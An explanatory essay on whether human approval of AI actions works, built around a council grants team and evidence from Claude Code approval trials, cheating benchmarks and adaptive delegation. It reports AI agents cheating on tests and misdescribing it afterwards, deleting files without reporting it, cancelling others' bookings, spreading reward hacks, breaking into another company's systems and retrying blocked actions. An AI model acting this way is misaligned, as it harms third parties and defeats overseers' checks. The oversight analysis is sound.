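It makes sense to write precise rules for the few acts that could seriously harm someone or that the law restricts, and to cover the rest with a principle and a default. Kuo and colleagues suggest publishing short rules together with the cases that people discussed while writing them, much as courts use both statutes and earlier judgments. The council could publish its rule on refusals with the case of the unreadable bank statement, which a new officer will probably remember better than the definition of "refusing".

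The council can check whether the draft is precise enough before publishing it. It could give five officers the draft and ten cases, and ask each officer separately whether anyone in each case broke a rule. If they disagree about four of the ten, the draft isn't ready, and the council knows which sentences to rewrite.

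## Whether human approval works and when rules should change

The council now requires an officer to read an applicant's letter before refusing a hardship grant. It can put the letter on the officer's screen, but it can't make the officer think about it. Every rule that relies on human approval has this weakness. Human approval means a person must agree to an AI system's proposal before it takes effect, and they can do that with one click, without considering it.

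### What makes approval real

Human approval is a real check if the approver would probably stop a bad proposal. To do that, the approver needs enough time, the right information, the competence to judge the proposal, and the power to refuse it without penalty. A council officer who lacks one of these can still approve every file, and the records will look the same as if the check were real.

| Condition | Real approval | A click |
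|---|---|---|
| Time | The officer has ten minutes for a file that takes ten minutes to read | The officer has forty files to clear before lunch |
| Information | The officer sees the letter and bank statements | The officer sees a summary and a score |
| Competence | The officer has worked out irregular incomes by hand | The officer has only ever seen the software's figures |
| Power to refuse | The officer's answer replaces the software's | The officer can only send the file back to the software |
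| No penalty | Nobody counts overrides against the officer | The officer must justify every override but no agreement |

Time is the easiest condition to check. Forty files at ten minutes each take six hours and forty minutes, so an officer who approved them all in a morning can't have read them. A team with enough time in a normal week may run out during an incident. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident at Anthropic that produces 5,000 warnings. At their usual rate of 50 or so a week, staff would take almost two years to clear them, unless they worked much faster.

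Information is harder to judge, because the approver may depend on the AI system for it. Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when asked about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. An approver therefore needs a log of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit, as well as the agent's own account.

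Even an accurate approval request may leave out the harm. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from Unless, a company that sells AI agents, describes someone in Australia who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list and moved its user up. Asking the user to approve the booking would have made no difference, because the user wanted a booking.

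Approvers may also drift towards whatever the AI recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour certain options, and people chose those options 86% of the time. We can't tell how far the agents changed people's minds without knowing how often people would have chosen those options anyway.

### The Claude Code trial

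The most detailed evidence on approval comes from programming. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode it asks permission before it acts, while in "auto mode" a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in everyday use, people approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless.

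To find out whether people would notice a dangerous permission request, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

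| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so human approval was a poor backup. Whatever made a command hard for the software to recognise seems to have made it hard for people too.

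Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so make up more of the testers who reach that point. Anthropic doesn't report whether it accounted for this.

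The exact figures deserve some caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the result look bad, because it was promoting a product that replaces manual approval. Unless is mistaken in arguing that Anthropic had less commercial reason to do so than anyone. A different set of dangerous commands might have changed the gap, but only a very unusual set would have closed it.

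Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

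Even so, the automated check is not good enough to use alone where mistakes would be very serious. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### From coding to a dismissal panel

Suppose the council's software recommends dismissing a grants officer, and a panel of three managers has to approve. The panel might meet twice a year and spend a whole afternoon on one case, with the officer in the room. A programmer may get hundreds of approval requests in a day, mostly about trivial things. The panel should therefore do better than 13.6%, and data from Claude Code's users provides some support for this. They rejected 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans Claude proposed for a whole piece of work. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't measure how many errors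 they catch, because they may reject a plan just because they want something different.

In another respect, the panel's job is harder. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it properly, but a recommendation to dismiss someone can be well written, consistent with the file, and still wrong because of something nobody wrote down. Each of the three managers may also assume that another has checked the evidence.

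A serious subject doesn't guarantee careful review either, as the hurried clerks in Poland's job centres showed. The council can't assume its panel will perform like the testers or much better, so it has to improve the conditions for review and then measure how the panel performs.

### Fewer approvals, and weightier ones

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often, because too many requests can lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission requests entirely or for a common type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

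Suppose 4 in every 100 of the council's AI proposals are wrong. An officer who glances at all 100 and catches 15% of the errors will usually find one or none. If a filter picks out 20 proposals that contain three of the four errors, and the officer uses the extra time per proposal to catch 70% of those errors, the officer will find about two.

The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 80 proposals, so the fourth error goes through. The council also comes to depend on the filter. A quick human look at those 80 probably wouldn't help much, because the coding trial suggests that people may not notice what the filter misses. Thoroughly checking a random few would at least let the council estimate how many errors the filter lets through.

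Approving a plan instead of each step also reduces the number of approval requests. An officer could approve an agent's plan to write to 30 applicants about missing payslips, then let it send the letters. But the agent may do something on the ninth letter that the plan didn't mention, so it should have to ask again when it departs from the plan.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The council could also have officers record their own decision before they see the software's recommendation. An officer reads the cleaner's application, enters "pay £400" with a one-line reason, and then sees that the software recommends refusal. The officer may still change the decision, but the record shows both versions. After a few months the council can see how often officers change their decisions after seeing the recommendation, and whether they mostly change them to refusals.

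This method uses up most of the time the council hoped to save, because the officer does the whole job before the software contributes anything. A hurried officer can also get around it by entering "refuse" on every file to reveal the recommendation. The method does little good if the officer has worked from an AI summary, since the software has already influenced the first answer. It makes sense to use it for every refusal and a random tenth of payments. It can't work for jobs such as reviewing ten thousand lines of code, where nobody could produce an independent version for comparison.

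### Limits fixed in advance

Some actions need no approver because the organisation never wants them to happen. Claude Code's auto mode calls these "hard denies", and they include sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. The automated check should never allow them, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies. *Unless* argues that such limits work better than approvals because somebody sets them once, with time to think, and doesn't have to stay alert all day.

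Foreseeing what the limit should cover is difficult. If the council blocks AI payments above £200, an agent handling a £400 request could make two payments of £200, so the limit has to apply to each applicant's total payments over a year. But that limit might then stop the AI from paying for a family's heating on a Friday night, leaving them without it until an officer arrives on Monday.

Agents may also try to get around a block. Pistillo and colleagues point out that blocking software stops only actions that somebody has defined as risky, and generally stops them one at a time, so an agent can keep trying alternatives. Repeated attempts should therefore count as a warning. Claude Code switches from auto mode to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

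### Planting errors to see who notices

An organisation can test how well its approvers work by giving them proposals it knows are wrong. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this for AI developers, which could plant flaws such as a hidden way for attackers to get in through a code change. The developer would then report what share of these flaws got past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. For decisions that only people may approve, it would report how many flawed proposals the approvers rejected.

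Other industries already test people with planted cases. American airport screeners see images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results only the inspectors know. AI developers have tested their monitoring software this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review its output.

At the council, a manager could take an old application, change the name, and count one payslip twice so the income looks too high. The software recommends refusal, and the file joins an officer's queue. If the officer agrees, the manager removes the file before a letter goes out.

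The council needs many planted files to estimate the catch rate precisely. If officers catch 12 out of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. If one file in fifty is planted, an officer who handles 50 files a week would take 20 weeks to see 20 planted files, so it is better to measure the team than to rank its members.

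It also has to count false alarms, where an officer overrides a sound recommendation. An officer who overrides every recommendation will catch all the planted errors but be useless as an approver. Suppose one officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors and wrongly overrides 5 of 100 sound recommendations, while a colleague catches 18 errors and wrongly overrides 60 sound recommendations. The colleague looks better only if the council ignores the false alarms.

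Planted errors have drawbacks beyond the time officers spend on fake applicants. Officers may feel that management is trying to trap them, and if it disciplines them over poor results, they will start looking for the tests instead of the errors. It would be fairer to tell them in advance that tests happen and to respond to poor results by reducing their workload. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the tests probably overstate how well people do in ordinary work, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

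### Why permission should name the system

All these measures assume that the council knows how often its AI goes wrong, and that rate depends heavily on which AI it uses. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

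OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Approving agents by supplier isn't specific enough either, because cheating rates also vary between models from the same company. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A council that permits "Google's AI agents" has therefore approved models with cheating rates ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%.

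These rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat when working for the council. Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the work agents do, and a grants agent may have fewer chances to cheat or more harmful ones. The ranking is still useful for choosing between two products. The rates also vary so widely that the council can't infer much about one system from evidence about another, so a permission should name the model, its version and the use.

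### When to reopen a rule

When a permission covers only a specific model version, the organisation needs to decide what happens when that version changes. It has good reason to reopen a rule when there is a new model, a new use or an incident, or when a fixed review date arrives.

A new model can be better at the work and still behave worse in other ways. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A slightly later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of any model in Gray Swan's tests. The two tests measure different things, but together they are a reason not to assume an update makes a system either safer or more dangerous.

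A supplier can also change how often its product asks for approval. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. An organisation that relied on the earlier default to enforce a rule that "AI acts only after approval" could have broken that rule as soon as the default changed. Administrators should set such options explicitly and treat a change in the default as they would a new model.

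A new use, such as having agents work in teams, can matter even when the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated themselves, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

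If the council tests one grants agent and then sets up ten that share their notes, the test is no longer much of a guide to how they will behave. Vaid also found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A team that catches a cheat should therefore reject it and also remove it from the shared notes.

An incident is the most obvious reason to reopen a rule, but organisations have to notice it first. In *When the machine should stop and call a human*, Bolling (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The breach lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realised that the company's own agents were responsible. The council should also reopen a rule after a near miss, or after another organisation has an incident with the same system, so that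 it can correct the rule before its own applicants are harmed.

Reviewing a rule on a fixed date catches gradual changes that nobody would treat as a reason to review it, such as officers spending less time on each file or a shift in the kind of people who apply. In the Australian case, software kept cancelling jobseekers' payments after Parliament had changed the law. A yearly check of the software against the law might have found the fault earlier. A change in the law should prompt an immediate review, but the fixed date is a backup if everyone misses the change.

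The council could put all this into the permission itself:

> The grants team may use the named system and version to pay clear cases up to £200. This permission ends on 30 June 2027 unless the head of the team renews it. The head of the team suspends the permission if the supplier changes the model or its default settings, if anyone wants to use the system for another purpose, or if the system pays the wrong person.

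A permission that expires is safer than one that lasts until somebody reviews it, because expiry gives the people who want to keep using the system a reason to hold the review. But suppliers release new versions so often that a full review each time would take up much of the team's year. The council could keep 50 old applications, including difficult ones, and run them through each new version. A short note is enough if the answers and the system's powers haven't changed; otherwise the team starts a full review.

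### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Reviews happen at intervals, while evidence arrives all the time. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes changing an AI system's authority continuously. The organisation starts with two recommendations, one from the AI and one from a reference process that it has checked independently. It then combines them:

*u* = *α* × *u*<sub>AI</sub> + (1 − *α*) × *u*<sub>ref</sub>

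The weight *α* is the AI's share of authority, from 0 to 1. Suppose the council's standard table gives a grant of £300 and the AI suggests £400. If *α* is 0.25, the council pays £325.

The weight depends on what the organisation believes about conditions it can't observe directly, such as whether the AI is reliable on the current applications. The organisation updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the earlier probability of each possibility by how likely the new evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

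Suppose the council thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI is reliable, meaning wrong in 5% of cases, and a 20% chance that it is unreliable, meaning wrong in 20%. An officer checks ten cases and finds two errors. A reliable system would produce exactly two errors about 7.5% of the time, and an unreliable one about 30% of the time. The new probability that it is reliable is:

(0.8 × 0.075) / (0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.5

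Dixon then measures the danger of delegating under such uncertainty, calling it "Belief-at-Risk":

BaR = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*

Here *H* is how uncertain the organisation is, from 0 to 1, *D* is how much its beliefs have just changed, and *C* is the loss it expects. If an error costs £100, the expected loss per case is £5 with a reliable system and £20 with an unreliable one.

| | Before the check | After the check |
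|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is reliable | 80% | 50% |
| Uncertainty, *H* | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Change in belief, *D* | 0 | 0.23 |
| Expected loss, *C* | £8 | £12.50 |
| Belief-at-Risk | 5.8 | 15.4 |

The organisation picks the weight *α* that best balances the value of the AI's advice against several penalties. One penalty is *α* × BaR, so uncertainty adds no penalty if the AI has no authority. Another grows with the square of the distance from the reference recommendation. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the council might maximise 20*α* − *α* × BaR − 10*α*². The best weight is then (20 − BaR)/20, which falls from 0.71 to 0.23 after the two errors. The grant falls from £371 to £323, which is closer to the council's standard table.

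The full model also accounts for how today's choice affects later ones. Dixon compared it with five simpler rules in simulated financial markets, using AI of four different qualities. The full model scored best with three of the four. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly reverted to the reference process did slightly better. The full model had an advantage because the scoring rewarded much the same things that it is designed to maximise.

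In the investment results, when the AI became unreliable, the adjusted portfolio grew by an average of 5.6% a year, while one that fully followed the AI lost 2.5%. With an excellent AI, the adjusted portfolio grew more slowly, by 6.1% against 8.9%. Dixon also replayed past markets with stored AI outputs, but hasn't tested the method in a working organisation.

An investor can follow the AI's suggestion with a quarter of the money, but the council must either approve or refuse the cleaner's grant. For yes-or-no decisions, *α* would have to mean something else, such as the share of cases the AI handles alone, and two identical applicants might then be treated differently. Another weakness is that the AI supplies the probabilities that update the organisation's beliefs. Dixon sensibly prevents an AI system from gaining authority just by reporting high confidence, but confidently wrong probabilities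 could still make the organisation more certain than it should be. The model tracks past reliability as a safeguard, but a council would do better to update its beliefs from officers' checks, as in the example.

### Whether gradual adjustment erodes reserved decisions

The main objection to continuous adjustment is that it could hand a decision to the AI without anyone agreeing to it. If the AI's weight in deciding refusals rises by 0.05 every three months, it goes from 0 to 0.8 in four years, and no single increase is big enough to bring to a meeting. By then officers have had less practice, fewer people maintain the reference process, and the council has little left to compare the AI with. The council might still formally describe refusals as a human decision.

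The objection is strongest when the reason for reserving a decision for people is unrelated to accuracy. If the council believes that a person in hardship deserves an answer from another person, a thousand correct recommendations aren't evidence against that belief. A formula that raises the AI's weight after each correct recommendation would turn a permanent restriction into a temporary one.

Defenders of adjustment can reply that authority shifts to software even without a formula. The officers who pasted letters into a chatbot gradually stopped checking its suggestions, and nobody could have identified when the software began making the decisions. A recorded weight at least shows the change. Fixed rules can also do harm, for example if families wait weeks for an officer to approve the kind of payment that the software has got right for two years.

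Both sides have a point, and the council can address most of their concerns by treating increases and reductions differently. The AI's authority can fall automatically when there is evidence of errors, because delay would expose applicants to more mistakes. An increase should require a named person to make the decision and give reasons, on a date when others can object. This will sometimes keep the AI's authority too low after a run of bad luck, which is another reason to fix a review date. If officers find two errors in ten payments, the limit could drop from £200 to £100 that afternoon, while raising it to £300 would need approval from the head of the grants team. The formula would not apply to refusals, where the AI's weight would stay at zero until the council itself votes to change it.
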